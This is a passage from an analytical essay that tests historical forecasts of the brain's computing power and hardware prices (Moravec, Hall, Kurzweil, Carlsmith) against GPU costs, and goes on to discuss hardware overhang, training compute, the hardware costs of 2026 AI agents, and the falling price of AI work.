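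Matching the brain's memory as well as its computing speed would have cost much more. Moravec estimated that memory at 100 terabytes. Each GTX 1080 has 8 gigabytes, so holding 100 terabytes would take 12,500 cards, at a cost of $7.5 million, while the cards needed for his 10^14 operations per second cost only about $6,700. The GTX 1080 has about a thousandth of the memory required by his rule of one byte for each instruction per second. Disk space was much cheaper. AI Impacts put the price of 10 to 100 terabytes at $300 to $3,000 in 2015, although a program that constantly needs all of its memory would run very slowly from disks.

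Hardware that matched the brain's rate of communication, measured in traversed edges per second, was more expensive still. AI Impacts estimated that it would cost between $200 million and $7 billion in 2015, or $4,700 to $170,000 an hour when spread over five years and including electricity. If this price also fell tenfold every four years, as AI Impacts assumed, it would reach $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028. So if communication is the brain's main bottleneck, affordable hardware had not arrived in 2016.

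### Which levels were affordable in 2016

The answer for arithmetic speed depends on the requirement and the budget. The table below follows AI Impacts' calculation in treating a budget of $100 an hour as equivalent to a purchase price of $2.6 million. It also includes Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, published four years later, for comparison.

| Requirement | Price in GTX 1080 cards | For $1,000? | For $1 million? | For $100 an hour? |
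|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 10^11 | $7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moravec, 10^13.5 | $2,100 | No, about half | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith, 10^15 | $67,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 10^16 | $670,000 | No | Borderline | Borderline |
| Spiking neurons, 10^18 | $67 million | No | No | No |

Moravec's level was clearly affordable for an organisation. Even at the highest price in AI Impacts' 2017 range, it cost about $95,000, less than a tenth of Hall's $1 million. The exception was for a customer renting at 2015 prices, when $5 million spread over three years came to about $190 an hour, nearly twice AI Impacts' estimate of the cost of a human worker.

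A household with $1,000 still could not afford Moravec's level of 32 teraflops. At the GTX 1080's price, $1,000 bought about 15 teraflops. By 2023 the RTX 4090 provided about 51 teraflops per $1,000. If progress was steady in between, $1,000 bought Moravec's level in about 2020, the date Hall had given in his own words.

Kurzweil's level was affordable only under favourable assumptions. About 1,100 cards would be enough if they ran at their rated speed. To stay within $1 million, the cards would have to deliver at least two thirds of that speed, and everything else would have to be free. A budget of $2.6 million allows them to run at about a quarter of their rated speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce GTX 1000 Series* lists the GTX 1080 as a 180-watt card, so 1,100 of them draw about 200 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $20 an hour, a fifth of the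 hourly budget.

### Hall's guess of $1 million

In August 2016, three months after the GTX 1080 came out, Hall guessed in *The coming AI phase change* that a machine able to run a human-equivalent AI in real time would cost about $1 million. This is far more than the $450 to $4,500 that follows from his 2009 figures, and more even than the $25,000 to $250,000 he gave in 2009.

Hall did not say how much computing power he meant, but the price gives some idea. A million dollars bought about 1,670 GTX 1080 cards, with a combined speed of 1.5 × 10^16 FLOPS. Carrying his 2009 price forward at his usual rate gives a similar figure, 2.2 × 10^16. Both are slightly above Kurzweil's level and at least 150 times the top of Hall's 2009 range. At AI Impacts' highest price per FLOPS for 2017, $1 million still bought 3 × 10^14 FLOPS, three times the top of that range.

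Hall might instead have been thinking of more expensive hardware. At $11 per gigaflop, the 2015 price of ordinary processors, $1 million bought 9 × 10^13 FLOPS, just within his 2009 range. But that would be odd, because he had based his 2009 price on graphics processors and said he had failed to foresee how much they would improve.

A higher requirement fits the rest of the post better. Hall complains that academic researchers lost time on clever but brittle solutions for "way-too-skimpy hardware". He writes that the brain does many things by brute force, which makes it robust. If a working AI also has to use brute force, it will need more computing power than the efficient programs behind Moravec's estimate. But this was one sentence in a blog post, and Hall called it a guess, so it is better evidence that he had become less optimistic than it is for any particular requirement.

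His budget in 2006 was also $1 million, which he already thought was enough for the more economical kind of AI. If computing had become a thousand times cheaper over the next decade, as his 2006 list assumes, the same machine would have cost $1,000 in 2016.

### How well the price forecasts did

The forecasts made between 2005 and 2009 were fairly accurate for 2016 but badly wrong for a few years later. The table compares them with the list prices of gaming cards, whose speeds are given for 32-bit arithmetic.

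| Forecast or product | Teraops for $1,000 in 2016 | Teraops for $1,000 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 curve | 65 | 50,000 |
| Hall's 2006 list | 63 | 32,000 |
| Hall's 2009 price, 2007 rate | 22 | 4,000 |
| GTX 1080 (2016) and RTX 5090 (2025) | 15 | 52 |

In 2016 the worst of these forecasts was too high by a factor of about four, or roughly two years of progress at the forecast rates. By 2025 Kurzweil's curve was too high by a factor of nearly a thousand. Newer cards are much faster at low-precision arithmetic, so the gap is smaller for AI programs that can use it. Bostrom was more careful about the long term, writing in 1997 that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years.

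Hall's 2007 rate looks even more accurate for a top-end PC than for $1,000 of hardware. It predicts a rating of 13.25, or 18 teraops, for 2016, and a PC with two GTX 1080 cards had 18 teraflops.

This success came partly from a change in the kind of hardware. Hall's 2007 rating was for a PC with several ordinary processor cores, while the 2016 machine gets nearly all its speed from graphics cards. Ordinary processors and graphics cards are good at different things, so a program written for one might not run well on the other.

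The forecast based on the 2009 price benefited from a similar change, because it started from a complete system at $2,500 per teraop but the table compares it with bare cards from 2016. In 2009, Hall noted that about $500 bought a couple of teraflops of graphics hardware, or roughly $250 per teraflop. The GTX 1080 cost $67 per teraflop in 2016. The price of bare cards therefore fell by a factor of less than four in seven years, whereas at Hall's rate it would have fallen by a factor of 56. At the actual rate, a tenfold drop takes about twelve years, which is within the range of 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts measured for the cheapest hardware. The slowdown that made the forecasts for 2025 wrong had probably begun well before 2016.

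Moravec's price forecasts are harder to score because he counted instructions on general-purpose computers. Grace extended his 1998 chart to 2015 and got 2.3 million MIPS for $1,000, which converts to about 1 teraflop. At $3 per gigaflop, $1,000 bought only a third of that, so his forecast was too optimistic by a factor of three. Compared with the GTX 1080 a year later, it was too pessimistic by a factor of about seven, assuming his curve doubles over that year.

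The same problem affects Moravec's 1988 forecast of about 10 teraops for about $1,000 by the 2030s, which Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls "remarkably accurate". The forecast was too cautious for graphics cards, since 10 teraflops cost only $670 in 2016. Gwern's verdict is easier to defend for ordinary processors, where 10 teraflops cost at least $110,000 in 2015, about a hundred times Moravec's price. If computing per dollar grew tenfold every six to eight years, that price would fall to $1,000 between about 2027 and 2031.

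### How well the requirement estimates did

Prices cannot show whether an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human was right. A buyer in 2016 could get 32 teraflops for a few thousand dollars, but nobody had a program with human abilities to run on them. An estimate can still be tested on simpler tasks and by checking whether its author kept to it.

Moravec's scale passed one small test. In 1998 he estimated that 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a robot to perceive its surroundings roughly in three dimensions. By 2004 the robotics company Seegrid was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight with about that much computing power. This supports his figures for robot vision, but it does not show whether the scale holds as far up as the human brain, which is 100,000 times higher.

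The authors also changed their figures a great deal. Moravec raised his requirement a hundredfold between the 1970s and 1998. Hall seems to have raised his by at least as much between 2009 and 2016, while Kurzweil later lowered his from 10^16 to 10^14. If Hall did mean 1.5 × 10^16 in 2016, each man's new figure was near the other's earlier one. Moravec changed his method of scaling, Kurzweil dropped a safety margin, and Hall apparently lost confidence in efficient programs. No new measurement of the brain forced any of these revisions.

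Changing the assumed level of human-equivalent computing power shifts a forecast of 2016 more than the errors in price do. Hall's 2006 list overestimated the computing power $1,000 would buy by a factor of four, which makes the date about two years too early. Replacing Moravec's level with the 1.5 × 10^16 implied by Hall's guess would delay the date by another 11 years at Hall's 2007 rate, or by another 27 years if each tenfold gain takes ten years.

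## Whether affordable hardware brings human-level AI

To predict when cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI, a forecaster must also assume how long the software will take. Anders Sandberg and the AI researcher Carl Shulman stated that assumption explicitly in 2010.

### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute versions of the argument to Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It has two premises and a conclusion:

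1. Hardware keeps improving exponentially, so processing power greater than the brain's becomes cheap within several decades.
2. Once it is cheap, programmers probably develop human-level AI within another two decades.
3. Human-level AI therefore probably arrives before 2060.

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, gives different dates. In this version, hardware becomes cheap by about 2040, software takes up to 30 years, and the final date is 2070. It also adds a step in which human-level AI rapidly improves itself. The two versions differ by ten years on the second premise, which suggests that the figure is a rough judgment.

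The argument is consistent with there being no human-level AI in 2016, because its second premise allows for a delay. An organisation could easily afford Moravec's level by about 2015, and adding two decades gives 2035. A household could afford it in about 2020, which gives 2040.

Hall argued that hardware matters because it affects whether human-level AI is worth the money to build. In the Foresight Institute's *AI*, he judged that programmers already had the techniques for a machine equivalent to "a dull but functional human", and that it would need one rack of servers full of graphics processors. But combining them would take a huge coordinated project, and he thought one more dull worker was not worth the expense. He thought cheaper hardware and better software might change that by 2020.

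Critics usually dispute the second premise, since having a fast computer is not the same as knowing how to program it. The best argument for the premise comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who says that more computing power makes workable algorithms easier to find. A researcher with a faster machine can try more ideas in a week, and can use simple, inefficient methods where a slow machine would require a clever shortcut. Slow computers held back Moravec's vision research in the 1970s.

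Legg thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, not hardware, because he expected computers running at 10^18 FLOPS to be commonplace by 2020. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* reports his 2009 forecast of human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He guessed that within ten years, work on neural networks and related methods would produce models good enough to fill the role of the cortex.

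His hardware forecast was much too optimistic, since even the fastest supercomputer of November 2026 runs at only about twice that speed. The range of dates he gave for AI has not yet passed. AI has advanced a great deal without the hardware he expected, which suggests that he overestimated the computing power this progress required.

The historical evidence that Shulman and Sandberg reviewed gives the second premise only moderate support. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets, but better software had often produced larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that AI needs rare insights that must come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one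 year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. More computing power shortens each experiment, but a researcher still has to see the result before designing the next one.

### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg then asked what happens just after the first human-level AI appears. If hardware is the constraint, researchers build the AI as soon as the largest project can afford the computing power, so running it takes nearly all of that project's hardware. The project cannot run many copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware.

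If software is the constraint, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, one human-level AI needs only a small part of the available computing power. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, lets the AI's owners immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions.

The size of the overhang depends on the delay and the rate at which prices fall. Suppose the software arrives 20 years after a given budget could first buy one human-level machine. The same budget would then buy 100,000 machines at Hall's rate of a tenfold gain every four years, or about 300 at a tenfold gain every eight years.

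Shulman and Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and gradual, and that people who think the software is difficult should expect human-level AI to come late and then spread or improve very quickly. Sandberg considered this dangerous because societies would have little warning and developers would have strong incentives to neglect safety in order to be first. He mentioned slowing Moore's law as a precaution but doubted that anyone would want to do it. Another option was to speed up brain emulation so that it arrived while hardware was still scarce. If slow progress in neuroscience delayed emulation, however, it would also arrive during a hardware overhang.

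This reasoning works best if the missing software arrives all at once. If programs improve gradually, companies use new hardware to run weaker systems in the meantime. Chips were in short supply in 2026 because so many people were already using AI. Even so, the owners of those chips could switch them to a better program within days, so hardware can be part of an overhang even while it is in use.

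A surplus of computing power can also develop after the breakthrough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that take over AI research and find better network designs, training methods and data. Each improvement would let existing chips run more copies of these systems, or more capable ones, without waiting for new hardware.

### Yudkowsky's objection

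The first premise assumes that the brain's computing power is a meaningful target for hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of MIRI, rejects this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a dialogue with imaginary forecasters. He points out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that comparing their operations seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either would use them.

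In his account, the arrival date depends on the hardware available, the knowledge available, and how much hardware someone with that knowledge would need. Forecasters have a good graph only for the available hardware. The hardware needed falls as researchers learn more, because "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". An estimate of that need based on today's methods is therefore predictably too high for a forecast thirty years ahead.

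He illustrated this with mixture-of-experts models, which split a neural network into parts. He did not expect the technique to succeed, but developers adopted it because such a model can reduce computation by using only some of its parts for each piece of text.

The comparison with energy is not entirely fair, because extra computing power often improved AI programs, while extra electricity by itself did not. Engineers could supply far more than 20 watts long before they had useful AI programs. Yudkowsky is still right that this does not imply AI will become human-level when computers match the brain's speed.

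Shulman replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that progress in AI comes from computing power, human research effort and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few, so he thought forecasters should give computing power the most attention. Computing power also helps indirectly, by allowing more experiments and making methods that need large computers more attractive. He cited comparisons of old and new programs on old and new machines as evidence that hardware had contributed more than software.

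Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing power would let the search methods of older game programs match AlphaGo, or let an early rule-based chatbot match GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Mark Xu tried to accommodate both views by suggesting that each algorithm improves with more computing power up to some limit and then gains very little, and that one of the main benefits of a new algorithm is a higher limit.

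Paul Christiano used chess to show that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on how it is measured. A modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware contributed much more than software. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because the 1995 program could not play that well on any realistic computer.

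Shulman's argument supports using hardware trends to forecast how fast AI improves, but it does not show that AI reaches the human level at 10^14, 10^16 or any other speed derived from the brain.

### The dispute over Moravec's prediction

Yudkowsky presented Moravec as an early example of the same mistake, saying he had wrongly predicted human-level AI for 2010. Several commenters said that Moravec had not predicted this. Christiano traced the date to the supercomputer forecast in the 1988 book. He called Yudkowsky's reading uncharitable and took Moravec to mean that AI would have transformative effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

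Gwern added that the 1998 forecast was also about hardware, and that Moravec had not committed to how long the software would take. In Gwern's view, affordable computing power allows research to begin in earnest. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised a failing argument in 1998, after ten more years had passed.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found two relevant claims in the 1988 book. Moravec expected human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer within 40 years, and seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50. The second claim gives a date of 2038, the year his 1998 preface gives for "humanlike competence". The commenters were right about what Moravec wrote, and his date for AI has not yet passed. But Yudkowsky's objection to the method does not depend on this example.

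### Running compute and training compute

Yudkowsky's dialogue also raises a problem that the classic forecasts left out, the difference between running compute and training compute. Running compute is the speed, in operations per second, needed to operate a finished system, while training compute is the total number of operations used to create it.

Moravec and Hall priced only the first because they expected people to write the software. Those programmers would need computers for trial and error, but not for one enormous calculation that produces the program. A brain emulation would not need training either, since the scan would already contain what the person had learned. Current AI systems get their abilities from training, which adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network as the network processes huge amounts of text and other data.

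OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A machine running at 10^13 operations per second, a plausible speed for operating a model of roughly that size, would have needed more than 60,000 years to train GPT-4. A household can therefore afford the hardware to run such a system even when only a large company can afford to create it.

Biology does not provide a clear figure for the computation needed to train a human-level AI. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations per second is probably enough to match the brain, which comes to about 10^24 operations over 30 years. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as many and did not produce an AI that could do everything an adult can. An imaginary forecaster in Yudkowsky's dialogue instead counts the computation that evolution used to design the brain and gets 10^43 operations. If AI chips kept improving at their recent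 rate of tenfold every 5.8 years, it would take 110 years to cross the 19 orders of magnitude between the two figures.

Yudkowsky rejects both figures for the same reason as before, which is that engineers would search for a design quite differently from evolution. He thinks the estimate based on evolution is predictably too high and appeals to people mainly because it requires no idea of how to design a mind. Cotra tries to allow for such differences by assuming that better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed each year.

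Training also changes the argument about overhang, because even an early, hardware-limited AI could arrive with many copies. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that if hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will use nearly all of it. But if training requires much more computing power than running the system, the developer can use the training cluster afterwards to run copies. GPT-4's training, spread over 100 days, required about 2 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for around 200,000 copies at 10^13 each, although limited memory would reduce the number.

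### Estimates from working AI systems

Forecasters in 2026 no longer have to rely only on the brain, because they can look at what capable AI systems use. A language model writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter the model uses and adds the result to a total, which makes about two operations per parameter. The formula is:

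Operations per second = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second

A model that uses 10^11 parameters per token and writes 50 tokens per second needs 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 operations per second. This rates 13 on Hall's scale, half a point below the Moravec level. People read about four words, or five tokens, per second. The same model would need 10^12 operations per second to write at that pace.

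These figures cover only the arithmetic for writing, but the hardware also needs enough memory speed and capacity. If each parameter takes one byte, the model's active parameters fill 100 gigabytes, and a computer serving one user has to read them all from memory 50 times per second, which is 5 × 10^12 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 has eight times the necessary arithmetic speed but only a fifth of the necessary memory speed. A mixture-of-experts model may also have to store about ten times as many parameters as it uses for any one token.

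Data centres reduce the problem by sharing each chip among many users. The chip can read a parameter from memory once and apply it to many people's text at the same time. A recent benchmark measures how many AI agents one chip can serve at an acceptable speed. According to NVIDIA, it replays recorded sessions of agents writing and testing software, and the test used the DeepSeek V4 Pro model. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip on a GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200.

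That is a 41-fold difference between two chips whose 8-bit arithmetic speeds differ only about 2.5-fold. NVIDIA attributes the gain partly to the links that join 72 GB300 chips into one system. An H200 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, and each agent takes up 1.4 × 10^15 of that capacity. On a GB300, each agent takes up about 9 × 10^13. The same agent doing the same work therefore appears to need roughly Carlsmith's figure for the brain on an H200 and Moravec's on a GB300.

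The benchmark also gives a new version of Yudkowsky's energy comparison. A megawatt supports 2,600 agents on H200 chips, or 385 watts each, and 61,400 agents on GB300 chips, or 16 watts each, which is slightly less than the brain's 20 watts. This reduction in power use did not make the agents more intelligent.

The most capable models need more hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once on all the AI chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 to 2027. They based the number of chips on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production. They estimated that these chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the leading models, they estimated enough agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is about 33 to 167 million agents,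 because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week.

By these numbers, an agent running a leading model uses roughly 11 to 57 times as much hardware as one running DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used the GB300 benchmark result, the agent's share of a chip is about 1 to 5 × 10^15 operations per second. This rough calculation puts the best systems of 2026 between Carlsmith's figure and the Kurzweil level.

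| Case | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 10^11 parameters per token, at human reading speed | 10^12 |
| The same model at 50 tokens per second | 10^13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agent, share of a GB300 | 9 × 10^13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agent, share of an H200 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 100 agents, each needing 10^13 | 10^15 |
| Leading model's agent, share of a GB300 | 1–5 × 10^15 |

The first, second and fifth rows count useful arithmetic, while the others give the rated speed of the hardware an agent occupies. The two measures can differ by more than a factor of ten.

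Long reasoning makes models harder to compare with a person. Many models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, which takes longer but does not raise the number of operations per second. A model that writes a hundred times as much text as one that answers directly needs a hundred times the speed to finish in the same time. A user can also give a problem to a hundred agents and keep the best answer. The computing power required for human-level work therefore depends on how long the user will wait and how many attempts the task needs.

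The answer also depends on the task, because the systems' abilities are uneven. According to 赵, in *Agent经济学拐点*, the best model completes 85% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of ordinary computer use, while people complete about 72%. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models tested in November 2026 on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff met the standard expected of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

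These systems show that hardware near Moravec's and Carlsmith's levels is enough for a large amount of skilled work. The hardware needed to do everything a person can do is still unknown. A better program might close the gap with no extra hardware, or developers might close it with larger models that need much more hardware.

### What an hour of AI work costs

With working AI systems, researchers can measure the cost of the work as well as the cost of the hardware, but "an hour of work" can mean two different things.

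In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates what an AI agent costs per hour of human work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Ord divides the cost of running the agent on such a task by the time the person would need. For example, if the agent costs $240 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, it costs $120 an hour.

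Other estimates are per hour of the agent's running time. 赵 reports that Fabrizio Serafini, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, put the cost of an agent that operates a desktop computer at $6 to $8 an hour in 2026. The cost ranges from $3 to $15, depending partly on how often the agent takes a screenshot and how much text it has to keep in context.

| Worker and task | Dollars per hour | What the hour measures |
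|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest task length | 0.40 | Human working time |
| Grok 4, near the limit of its ability | 13 | Human working time |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | 13 | Human working time |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | 120 | Human working time |
| OpenAI's o3, 90-minute tasks | 350 | Human working time |
| Computer-using agent, 2026 | 6–8 | Agent's running time |
| Outsourced office worker in India | About 10 | Paid time |
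| Office worker in the United States | 30–45 | Paid time |

The first five rows come from Ord and the last three from Serafini. Ord's figures show that a system can be much cheaper than a person on short tasks but more expensive on tasks near the limit of its ability. GPT-5's cost passes AI Impacts' threshold of $100 an hour at a task length between 45 minutes and two hours. An agent at its limit also fails half the time. If every failure means paying for another attempt, o3's $350 an hour becomes about $700 per hour of successful work. Whether costs at the limit rise from one model to the next is disputed.

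Chip rental prices give a rough check on Serafini's figure. Nebius rents out a B300, the kind of chip in a GB300 system, for $9.50 an hour, or 17 cents per agent when 57.5 agents share it. For a leading model, with perhaps one to five agents per chip, the rent is about $2 to $9.50 per agent per hour, which is consistent with $6 to $8. Customers also pay for the developer's profit and for unused capacity, so the low end is optimistic.

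People who run many agents can still spend more on them than on a salary. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro, whose team spends far more on computing than on its employees. Some heavy users have monthly bills above $150,000, which is over $200 an hour around the clock. These bills reflect how much work people give to agents and do not show that one agent costs more than one person.

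The cost per hour also leaves out checking. Serafini notes that a completion rate of 85% means 15 failures in every 100 tasks, while office procedures often require every step to be right. A business therefore has to pay for repeated attempts, software that detects errors and people who handle the exceptions. For this reason, a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the price of a correct test answer.

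### Cheaper chips and better software

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a fall of about 725-fold.

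Cheaper chips account for only about a sixth of this annual fall, counted in orders of magnitude. By Epoch AI's measure, AI chips' performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the 13-fold fall by 1.49 leaves an almost ninefold fall that must have other causes.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of better software. They calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by their price. For the models that offered the best scores for their price, they estimated that the cost of reaching a similar score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining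 improvement, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

| What becomes cheaper or better | Factor per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed test score, Roodman and Bye | 13 | 11 months |
| A fixed test score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 | 12–17 months |
| Algorithms alone, Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 years |
| AI chips, Epoch AI | 1.5 | 5.8 years |

The chip figure probably understates what hardware contributes, because it counts peak arithmetic and leaves out faster memory and better links. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. If performance per dollar grew by the same extra factor of 1.8, hardware for running agents improves about 2.6-fold per dollar each year. The other causes then account for a fivefold fall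 instead of a ninefold one. Software would still contribute more than hardware, unless most of that fivefold fall came from competition or subsidies.

Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge extra until competitors catch up. In their data, the cost of a given score initially falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. A reader pointed out that AI companies lose money and may be selling below cost, in which case prices have fallen faster than costs. Test scores can also be a misleading guide to other work. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had so few models that their results are consistent with no price fall at all.

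The rate at which prices fall also varies widely with the level of performance. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual fall for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. Their overall rate is lower than some earlier ones partly because they measured the price of running the whole test, not the price per token. A newer model may be cheaper per token but use many more tokens to reach its answer.

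Algorithmic progress matters for the classic forecasts because it keeps reducing the computing power needed for a fixed ability. If algorithms improve threefold each year, that requirement falls by a factor of ten every 2.1 years, so crossing the five orders of magnitude between Minsky's and Kurzweil's levels would take about ten years. With improvements in AI chips alone, it would take 29 years. A forecaster who holds the requirement constant and extrapolates only hardware prices therefore ignores the faster of the two trends. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that knowledge steadily changes how much hardware a task needs.

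Researchers cannot use the trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive, however, because they can measure it only for abilities that some model already has. Nobody knows the starting price of an ability that no model has reached. Developers have also spent much of the savings on higher performance. The cost of running a whole test on new models has stayed level or risen because better models are often larger and reason for longer. A single run of SWE-bench Verified can cost thousands of dollars.

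The larger share for software also does not refute the hardware argument. Researchers found many of the better algorithms by running experiments on increasingly large computers, as one would expect from Legg's point. Dividing a fall in price between chips and software cannot show how much of the software researchers would have developed without those computers.
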